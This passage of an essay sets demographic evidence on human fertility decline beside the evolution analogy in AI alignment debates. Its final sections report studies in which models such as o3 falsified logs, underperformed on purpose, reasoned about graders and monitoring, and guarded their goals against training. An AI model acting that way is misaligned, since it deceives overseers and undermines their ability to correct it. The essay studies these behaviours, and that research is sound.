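| Rural people who no longer herd | 6.8% | 47% |
| City dwellers | 13.4% | 95% |
| Adults in the United States | 38.8% | not asked |

None of the herders was obese. City dwellers weighed about 9 percent more for their height than rural Turkana, and Americans weighed 32 percent more than the city dwellers, though Americans also have different ancestry.

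Rural people who had given up herding ate far more sugar and cooking oil than herders did, but did not differ significantly from them on any of the ten measurements. Lea and colleagues suggest a threshold, with heart health worsening only when people's way of life changes a great deal. They also note that living foragers have no healthier hearts than herders or gardeners. The evidence therefore supports a late, sharp decline in heart health that came with industrial life rather than with farming. The threshold is less certain, because the combined score in the table rose significantly when people stopped herding.

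Turkana born in densely populated places had worse results as adults whether they later lived in the city or the countryside. People who move to cities may differ from those who stay, but the choice to move can't fully explain these results because people don't choose where they are born.

Diet only partly explains poor cardiometabolic health. In *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health* (2026), Watowich, Arner and colleagues compared about 3,700 Turkana with 1,119 Orang Asli, the indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia. In both groups, housing, electricity, piped water and household goods predicted health better than diet did, probably because people who have these things move less. Avoiding effort may therefore contribute to illness as much as eating too much of a food people evolved to like, as in Yudkowsky's example of ice cream.

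The Turkana's genes show adaptation to herding. In *Adaptations to water stress and pastoralism in the Turkana of northwest Kenya*, Lea, Caldas and colleagues (2025) sequenced 367 genomes from the Turkana and their neighbours. The clearest sign of selection was near *STC1*, a gene that helps the kidneys respond to dehydration. They estimate the strength of selection at about 4 percent per generation, several times the typical figure in ancient European DNA. Herders and city dwellers now have different levels of two substances used to test kidney function. But nobody has shown that the variants that help in the desert do harm in the city, or that city dwellers who carry them have fewer children.

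### Illness after the children are born

The Tsimane of Bolivia have very healthy hearts but lose many of their children. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* attributes their low risk of heart disease to hard physical work, limited food and very little obesity, which seem to outweigh the constant inflammation caused by infections. *Testosterone is positively associated with coronary artery calcium* reports heart scans of 719 Tsimane aged 40 to 94, in which higher testosterone was associated with more calcium in the arteries, a sign of heart disease. Testosterone builds muscle and supports male fertility, so selection may have favoured reproduction at the expense of health in old age. *The Evolutionary Misfit* describes the general result as bodies "sufficient for reproduction yet suboptimal for long-term health".

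City life could therefore damage health while raising fitness, as settling down seems to have done for the Agta. Suppose that 20 percent of children die before they grow up in the countryside and only 5 percent do in the city, but city food and inactivity kill many adults at 60 who would otherwise have lived to 75. With the same number of births, city families would raise 19 percent more children, and the earlier adult deaths would prevent hardly any births. Illness caused by city life would lower fitness mainly if it made conception or pregnancy harder, or killed grandparents whose help kept children alive. The Turkana studies are evidence of a mismatch in health, but they did not count surviving children, so they don't show whether there is also a mismatch in fitness.

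The Tsimane's population growth suggests that industrial goods may at first even raise fitness. Their population has been growing by more than 3.5 percent a year, enough to double in 20 years, while roads, outboard motors and some modern medicine have been reaching their villages. It might have grown quickly anyway, as other small societies have when recovering from epidemics. But contact with the market has not yet lowered their fertility below replacement.

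### How large the gap is now

Longman and Shaw report, based on United Nations figures, that two-thirds of the world's people live in countries with below-replacement fertility. In Finland, which is typical of rich countries in this respect, people born between 1969 and 1972 had an average of about 1.8 children by age 46. Fertility began to decline much later in Africa, about three decades before Liu and Lummaa's 2013 review.

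The most useful records for measuring the gap come from Sweden. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) traced 13,672 people born in an Uppsala hospital between 1915 and 1929, along with all their descendants up to 2009. The original group averaged 1.7 children each. Because this average includes members who died young, the group needed exactly two children each to replace itself, and it fell 15 percent short.

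They did this mostly without the pill. The women typically had their first child at about 25, and were between 31 and 45 when the United States approved the pill in 1960. Their parents had averaged 3.2 children, so family size seems to have nearly halved in one generation. The true fall was probably smaller, because a couple with seven children had more chances to appear in the hospital's records than a couple with one, and childless couples could not appear at all.

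Among these Swedes, the number of later descendants rose in a straight line with the number of children, even in the largest families. If most couples could have raised six children, the average person left 72 percent fewer descendants than possible. If they could have raised only four, the loss was still more than half. The estimated loss was about 10 percent for Ghanaian women with eight births and 27 percent, a doubtful estimate, for women in Mali who stopped at seven. All of these maximums are uncertain, but no plausible correction would make the Swedish loss as small as the Ghanaian one.

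Yudkowsky is therefore right that the modern gap between human motives and reproductive fitness is unusually wide. Some Portuguese nobles were already failing to replace themselves in the sixteenth century, but such groups were rare before 1800.

### Do small families pay off later?

A small family might still leave more descendants in the end if its children do well enough. Goodman and her colleagues tested whether this could explain small families in Sweden. They estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, multiplied this by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the original person, and added up the results.

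Children from small families did better in life. Children from families of one or two scored a third of a standard deviation higher at school than those from families of seven or more, and later had higher incomes. Part of this advantage lasted to the parents' great-grandchildren, but it did not produce more descendants. People from small families were no more likely to marry, and neither they nor their children had larger families than people from big ones. A person's number of children predicted the long-term estimate well, with a correlation of 0.84.

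Poorer families had children younger and so had more great-great-grandchildren by 2009. Goodman and colleagues explain that this apparent lead means little, because when each generation is smaller than the last, having children sooner only makes the family line shrink sooner.

The same researchers describe an earlier study in which Hillard Kaplan and colleagues questioned men at service stations in Albuquerque, New Mexico. There too, having a small family helped the men's children get more schooling or wealth, but those children did not have more children of their own. The sample was less representative and covered only one further generation, so the study is useful mainly because it found the same pattern in a country with a much weaker welfare state.

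The Swedish result is observational, and couples who had six children may have been healthier or fonder of family life than couples who had two. Their children could have inherited these traits, which would partly mask any reduction in the number of descendants each child left because of growing up in a large family. But the masked effect would have to be large to favor small families. A couple with two children can match the descendants of a couple with four only if each of their children leaves twice as many, and the Swedish children of small families had no reproductive advantage.

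A desire for small families that increases fitness only in a famine is poorly adapted to a country that no longer has famines. These Swedes lived through no disaster, which is when wealth might matter most. If 80 percent of rich descendants but only 40 percent of poor ones survived some future famine, two rich children would add as much to fitness as four poor ones. Such disasters did happen in the past, and *When fecundity does not equal fitness* found a trade-off between the number of children and their prospects among Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before health care improved.

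### Status and children in industrial countries

In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining argued that rich families in modern societies do not use their wealth to have more children, and called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. Daniel Pérusse's 1993 study of French Canadian men also did not find that higher-status men had more children, though a later critic thought his sample contained too many rich and educated men. If people still sought status as eagerly as their ancestors had, but it no longer led to more children, seeking status would no longer serve reproductive fitness as it once had.

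Later research found that the link has weakened in some places, reversed in others and survived in a few. According to earlier work summarized in *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, wealthier people usually have more children where people grow or catch their own food, but often have the same number or fewer where people depend on markets. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that women of higher social position in Chile had fewer children.

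In northern Europe, however, poor men have fewer children than rich men. Goodman and her colleagues found that sons of poor Swedish families had fewer children than sons of rich ones, mainly because more of them had none. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet had reported much the same in 2008. Andersson, Jalovaara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A matter of time* (2023), using the records of 219,086 Finns. About 8 percent had never lived with a partner by age 46, and both men and women with low incomes were more likely to be childless. Whether people had ever lived with a partner accounted for most of the difference. Among those who had, people with more partners usually had fewer children, except among the poorest men.

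The evidence on intelligence is just as mixed. Soares says that smarter people in the ancestral past tended to have more children. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a review which found that smarter people in modern Western countries tended to have fewer. But it also cites a study of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, in which those with higher test scores had clearly more children.

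Among these Finns and Swedes, as in the invented village after contraceptives arrived, richer men still have more children than poorer men, although nearly all men have far fewer than they could. Behavioural ecologists were slow to measure these patterns. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, they took low birth rates to mean that people in industrial countries were not maximising fitness, so they studied these countries less than small-scale societies.

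### Why families became small

Researchers have proposed four main causes of fertility decline: contraceptives, better child survival, costly schooling and the spread of a preference for small families. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* separates how small families began from how they spread and why they last, and the answers could differ.

According to the argument from contraceptives, sex used to lead to children whether or not people wanted them, so selection never had to produce sound judgement about how many to have. When modern contraceptives arrived, births fell and nothing corrected the fall. If this is right, births should drop when contraceptives become available, even if people want as many children as before. The timing is evidence against contraceptives as the main cause. The Uppsala generation had some modern methods, since factories made rubber condoms long before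 the pill, but French couples in the 1760s limited births mainly by withdrawal.

Among the Tsimane, women near town wanted smaller families than women further away, but had hardly begun to have them. If cheap, reliable contraceptives reached these women, their families could shrink within a few years. Fertility can decline without contraceptives, but they probably make the decline faster and more complete where people already want fewer children.

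Better child survival explains a different part of the fall. If half of all children die, a couple who want two grown children need about four births. If almost none die, they need two, so births would halve but the couple would have as many descendants as before. This could explain much of the fall in births from the high levels of the past. It can't explain why so many populations went below replacement, or why couples who could now raise six children don't.

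Kaplan's explanation relies on schooling. He thinks people evolved to want wealth and status for themselves and their children, and to limit births when more children would threaten these. Foragers limited births only modestly, because there was only so much a parent could usefully give a child. In a wage economy, children keep gaining from more spending on education, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. This fits the Swedish finding that having few brothers and sisters helped most in families that were already well off. It fits French villages in the 1760s less well, since few families there could have been saving for a long education. It also doesn't obviously explain why people would have no children rather than one or two, and about a quarter of the Uppsala group had none (including those who died young).

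If a preference for small families spread from person to person, birth rates should vary with religion and social ties even among people who face the same costs. The best evidence for this is Blanc's comparison of people living in the same French districts. Those whose parents came from more religious places had more children, although they presumably faced the same prices and schools as their neighbours.

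In most modern countries it is much harder to tell whether parents have fewer children because schooling is expensive or because a preference for small families has spread, since the two arrive together. A new school costs parents money and takes away their children's labour, but it also exposes children to teachers who may have small families themselves. Researchers would need places where one changed without the other, such as a district that abolished school fees while its teachers and religion stayed the same.

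People mostly get what they want under every explanation, so Yudkowsky's claim doesn't depend entirely on which one is right. But the cause affects how suddenly motives stopped serving fitness. If contraceptives were enough to cause the break, it would have come within a few decades of their invention. If people first had to want fewer children, it could have begun in one village and not the next, centuries before the pill or decades after it.

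### Is industrial life itself a sharp break?

Longman and Shaw make the strongest case that industry changed human biology abruptly. Most people now live in cities, and in several rich countries they spend about 93 percent of the day indoors. Only three generations have passed since industrial growth sped up in the 1950s, far too few for genes to respond much. They cite evidence that women under high stress were 29 percent less likely to conceive, and that sperm concentration fell by about half between 1973 and 2018 as air pollution rose. Diet, body weight and much else also changed in those 45 years, so the correlation is weak evidence that pollution caused the decline.

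They also infer lower fitness from damage to sperm, immunity and thinking rather than from the number of children people have, and they acknowledge that good studies linking industrial surroundings to fitness are scarce. *Current global status of male reproductive health* also lists pollutants as one possible cause of falling birth rates, alongside contraception, the cost of children and later parenthood.

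Pollution may well prevent some couples from having children they want, and it could become a more important cause of low fertility if sperm counts keep falling. But it can't explain why so many couples try to avoid pregnancy. The dates also fit badly, because the decline in sperm that Longman and Shaw describe begins in 1973, when the youngest women in the Uppsala group were about 44.

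## What the history does to the argument about AI

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train a model to predict human writing. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores its answers, and training adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody writes the model's motives into it, just as nobody wrote human motives. The inference from human history to AI has five steps:

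1. Under ancestral conditions, human motives led people to do what served their fitness.
2. Motives and fitness came apart only after people's powers and surroundings had changed radically.
3. Developers train AI by a process that resembles natural selection in the ways that matter here.
4. An AI's motives may therefore produce good behaviour in familiar conditions and bad behaviour once it has far greater powers.
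5. So good behaviour from today's models is weak reassurance about much more capable ones.

Only the first two steps of the argument are historical. The claim that training resembles selection is about machine learning, and some researchers do describe training that way. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) quotes a model in which an AI contains many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what it does and that gain or lose influence through selection.

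A more modest argument is that training a mind for some result doesn't make the mind want that result. People alive today are enough to prove this, so it doesn't depend on prehistory. dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 biological children. No ordinary life produces nearly as many, yet few men want to copy him. That would be true whether human motives stopped serving fitness in 1960 or had never served it well. The date matters only to the question of whether anyone could have predicted the failure.

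### Did natural selection have a goal that people could fail?

Soares thinks it is uncontroversial that people are not fitness maximisers. He imagines an offer to kill you now and turn your atoms into something that only spreads your genes. A fitness maximiser would accept, but almost everyone would refuse. He finds it more debatable, though still clear, that the future would go badly if an AI cared about human good only in the way that people care about their fitness.

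But a person can refuse that offer and still raise as many children as she can, so the refusal doesn't show how many descendants she loses because of her motives. Soares expects this kind of loss to grow as a mind gains power, because slightly different goals can lead to very different actions when someone pursues them to the limit. Human history supports this only in part. Early kings used their power to have far more children than their subjects, while the richest English ducal families raised fewer than the average family.

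Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges how well evolution aligned humans by counting copies of their genes. By his estimate, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. He also argues that if intelligence usually stopped animals from reproducing, there should be ruins left by intelligent species that died out, and nobody has found any.

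Commenters replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if this makes the population shrink. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10 percent more children than non-carriers, but also does harm that reduces everyone's number of children by 30 percent once the whole population carries it. Carriers always have more children than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to everyone. The average person then has 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 times as many children as before. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, even though it would have made the population grow.

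Cannell answers that the choice of measure hardly matters, because humans are a success by any reasonable measure, whereas an AI that killed everyone would score zero by human standards. This is a fair objection to equating low birth rates with extinction. But it doesn't show that population size is a good test of motives, because a population can grow while people fall further short of the number of children they could have raised.

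Cannell also expects selection to correct the modern shortfall, as genes for actively wanting children become more common. The equivalent for AI would be retraining, which works only while developers still control the model. He accepts that his comparison fails if a single AI suddenly takes over the world. Billions of people with varied motives can keep a species going even if many of them have no children, but if a lone AI had the wrong motives, there would be no other AIs to offset them.

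Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, defines success more broadly still. On her account, selection favours whatever lasts, including ideas and tools as well as genes, and humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. This account is hard to apply to AI because survival helps with almost any goal. An AI that shared none of its developers' goals would probably also be good at surviving, so humanity's ability to survive is poor evidence that a maker can give a mind a chosen goal.

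Kaj Sotala disputes that evolution had a goal. Fitness is a measure of selection, and what selection rewards can reverse. Bacteria may do best by making a toxin at one time and not making it at another. By contrast, a program learning the board game Go is rewarded for winning throughout its training. Sotala thinks people ended up with a jumble of motives because selection never trained them consistently on one explicit goal, and that developers who train an AI consistently on one could get more reliable results. He accepts that an AI's behaviour may change by some unknown amount in new conditions, but denies that human history shows the change will be catastrophic by default.

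One answer to Sotala is that what matters is how abstract people's goals are, not how many they have. Curiosity, sympathy and the fear of death are ancient, but they led people to wipe out smallpox only after disease was understood. An observer in earlier centuries would have seen no sign that humans wanted to eradicate diseases. Sotala replies that people in the distant past would have understood the motive and cheered. They probably would have, but a motive can be familiar to one's ancestors without serving fitness. When rich English couples began having smaller families around 1780, they probably wanted nothing their grandparents would have found strange.

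dynomight takes a middle position, dividing fitness into sub-goals such as food, safety, friends, status, mates and parenting, and rating how strongly modern people still pursue each one. The average is 8.2 out of 10. The ratings are admittedly invented, but the general picture seems right: people still want most of what their ancestors wanted, and getting it no longer adds up to many descendants. dynomight also suggests judging evolution's success relative to how much human surroundings have changed, and notes that an AI's surroundings could change much more.

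### Are people and AI systems trained alike?

Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human case differs from the one that worries the pessimists, in which a developer trains a system in one environment and then uses that same system in another. Each human brain starts learning at birth, and a child born in a modern city learns from different experiences than a forager's child does. In Pope's terms, the two children are different "training runs" rather than one system moved to a new environment, so it is no surprise that they turn out differently.

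The link in France between parents' religious origins and family size fits Pope's view well, but upbringing can't explain every change. If reliable contraceptives reached the Tsimane women who already want smaller families, and births fell within a few years, those women's behaviour would have changed without any change in their upbringing.

Pope's objection also leaves part of the argument intact. Developers regularly train new models on new data with new methods. Anyone who takes the good behaviour of this year's model as evidence about next year's is reasoning from one training run to another, and Pope himself describes the human case as being about that kind of reasoning.

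Pope has a separate explanation for why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the species once. For most of the past, nearly all of that learning was lost when people died. Once culture passed on even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times as fast as genes could change. AI developers already use most of their computing power for the learning itself, so Pope sees no similar store of lost learning to recover. He still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research, but he expects a less abrupt jump than the human one. If he is right, developers may have more time to notice problems than the human case suggests.

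Yudkowsky and Soares used the comparison with evolution again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that selection wasn't trying to produce creatures that would go on maximising fitness in new environments, whereas AI developers do want good behaviour to carry over. Developers also have tools that selection lacked:

- They can watch a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave.
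- They can shape a single mind in detail, while selection could only choose between genomes.
- They can look inside the network and partly understand it.
- They can train against a desire to spread or gain power, which selection strongly rewarded.

There is some evidence that developers can train models to behave well in ways that carry over to new areas. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. One open model also improved in areas its training had not covered. The results for other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data were not good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

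Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had misread the book. On Gillen's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to show only that the relationship between training and the resulting motives is complicated and nobody understands it well. To reach their much stronger conclusion, they add that some of the complications are hard to spot and hard to fix, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its own goals or built further AIs. MacAskill's tools would have to work on these complications.

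Testing is hardest in the situation that matters most, when the subject really has great power. A general who would seize power with an army behind him may behave perfectly while he commands one battalion, and a test subject told that he now has absolute power won't believe it.

If Gillen is right, the book's argument depends less on the historical claim than its critics suppose, and more on whether work with present models can reveal the faults that matter later. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly defend their view that it can't, and that they assume superintelligent AI will be so unlike today's systems that studying today's can teach us nothing. If AI improves continuously instead, developers will get more than one chance to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a sudden jump.

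### What an early or a late break would imply

If people's motives had left them with far fewer descendants long before modern technology, that would be bad news in one way, because it would mean that motives can fail without any radical change in a mind's powers. Small changes can be enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin is a trivial change to the game, but it separates the two goals. The kibbutz children who avoided one another as partners are a human example.

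An early break between human motives and reproductive fitness would also be good news, because faulty motives in AI should then show up in today's models. Someone might think there is an even chance that a model's motives are faulty. If faulty motives have an 80 percent chance of causing visible trouble by now, and sound motives cause none, seeing no trouble should lower that estimate to one in six. If faulty motives cause no trouble until circumstances change radically, seeing none so far should leave the estimate at one in two.

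That second calculation is the pessimists' case. If human motives stopped serving reproductive fitness only recently, people who trust current models and people who fear them both expect good behaviour now, so seeing it can't settle their disagreement. When a current model misbehaves, pessimists can reasonably cite this as evidence that its motives are faulty, but they can't also claim that this fault would have stayed hidden until the model became far more powerful.

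They could reply that a model may have several faults that appear at different times, as human beings did. The Fore were dying of kuru, caught by eating their dead out of love, before they had any modern technology, while most people's motives began to produce very small families only in the past two centuries or so. People who find and fix an early fault may therefore learn little about a later one.

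The French decline in births also complicates the view that human motives stopped serving reproductive fitness only with modern technology, because it seems to have followed a loss of Church influence and not a new method of preventing births. An AI could likewise start to behave differently because its view of what it is allowed to do had changed, even if it had gained no new abilities. dynomight has a related worry that when AI systems exchange ideas, the ideas that spread best might be those that encourage the systems to copy themselves, whatever goal their developers had chosen.

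### Which pattern do current models resemble?

AI researchers can come close to running a model through the same situation twice with one thing changed. This makes its motives easier to test than those of a forager, whose day an anthropologist can't repeat.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a stretch of reinforcement learning for o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This training was meant to make o3 more capable and came before any safety training. As it went on, o3 reasoned more and more about how a grader might score it and whether anyone was monitoring it. The share of conduct tests in which o3 wrote that it was probably being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, although this stage of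 training had included no such tests.

Later training changed o3's visible behaviour, but unevenly. One test pushes the model to falsify a log to avoid a penalty. At the end of capability training, o3 misbehaved in 95.2 percent of cases and reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9 percent. In the released version, the figures were 0.7 and 2.7 percent. o3 might have acquired better motives or learned not to write such thoughts down, and OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which. In another test, where a high score would count against the model's release, deliberate underperformance and similar misconduct rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

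Højmark and colleagues tried to separate good motives from a desire to please the grader. The two lead to identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so the researchers trained models on invented documents that made them believe the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. They then measured how often each model followed the grader's supposed preferences.

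Højmark and colleagues first tested whether the method could detect a model that seeks reward. According to Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percent in an ordinary open model and 86 percent in a copy that researchers had trained to cheat its graders. They then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in its capability training. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that this kind of training increases reward-seeking. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests that this happens because working out what the grader wants is a reliable way to score well on almost any task.

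These findings look more like an early break than a late one. The faults appeared during ordinary training, in models that were far from able to take over the world, and researchers could detect them. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that pre-release tests had not revealed in advance that its models would seriously misbehave. The misbehaviour occurred in an unusual setting, while the models were still pursuing their assigned tasks. So the conduct of current models is evidence about their motives, and some of it is unfavourable.

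The good conduct is harder to interpret. A released model that almost never falsifies a log could have good motives, or it could expect a grader to catch it. If it expects to be caught, it might behave well only until it believes nobody is checking. That would be the kind of late break the pessimists fear, though a test like Højmark's might reveal the motive much earlier.

The comparison with humans also fails in an important respect, because no forager knew what natural selection rewarded, whereas models like o3 reason about their graders. Yudkowsky's claim that training for a score doesn't produce a mind that pursues the score may therefore be less true of AI than of people. A reward-seeking model is more like the imagined forager who wanted only grandchildren than like an ordinary forager, though OpenAI cautions that it may be hard to tell whether a model wants reward for its own sake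 or as a means to something else. Either way, the model may not do what its developers want, because the grader's score is only a proxy for that.

Some models even consider how training will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model sometimes reasoned, without prompting, that if it misbehaved now, training could reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared, but a model could protect bad goals in the same way, by behaving well until training was over. Its behaviour would then change only after training because the model had planned it. This has no counterpart in human history, since foragers did not have many children in order to stop selection from altering their descendants' tastes.

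### How much one species can establish

Even a perfectly clear human history would be a single case. Suppose someone is estimating what share of trained minds behave well until a radical change and then fail, and starts by treating every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Learning that humans followed this pattern should raise the expected share from a half to two-thirds, but the 90 percent range for the true share would still run from 22 to 97 percent. Foragers, farmers and city dwellers can't count as three separate cases, because they inherited much the same motives from the same ancestors.

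That calculation also depends on natural selection being a typical way of training a mind, and Pope and MacAskill give good reasons to doubt that it is. The human case shows that a process can select for one thing for a very long time and produce minds that want other things, but it can't show how often this happens, how large the resulting failures are or how much warning comes first.

Researchers can study those questions more directly in AI. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several kinds of training. Developers can also retrain a model under different conditions to see whether the same fault appears, whereas nobody can rerun the last 50,000 years of human history without farming.
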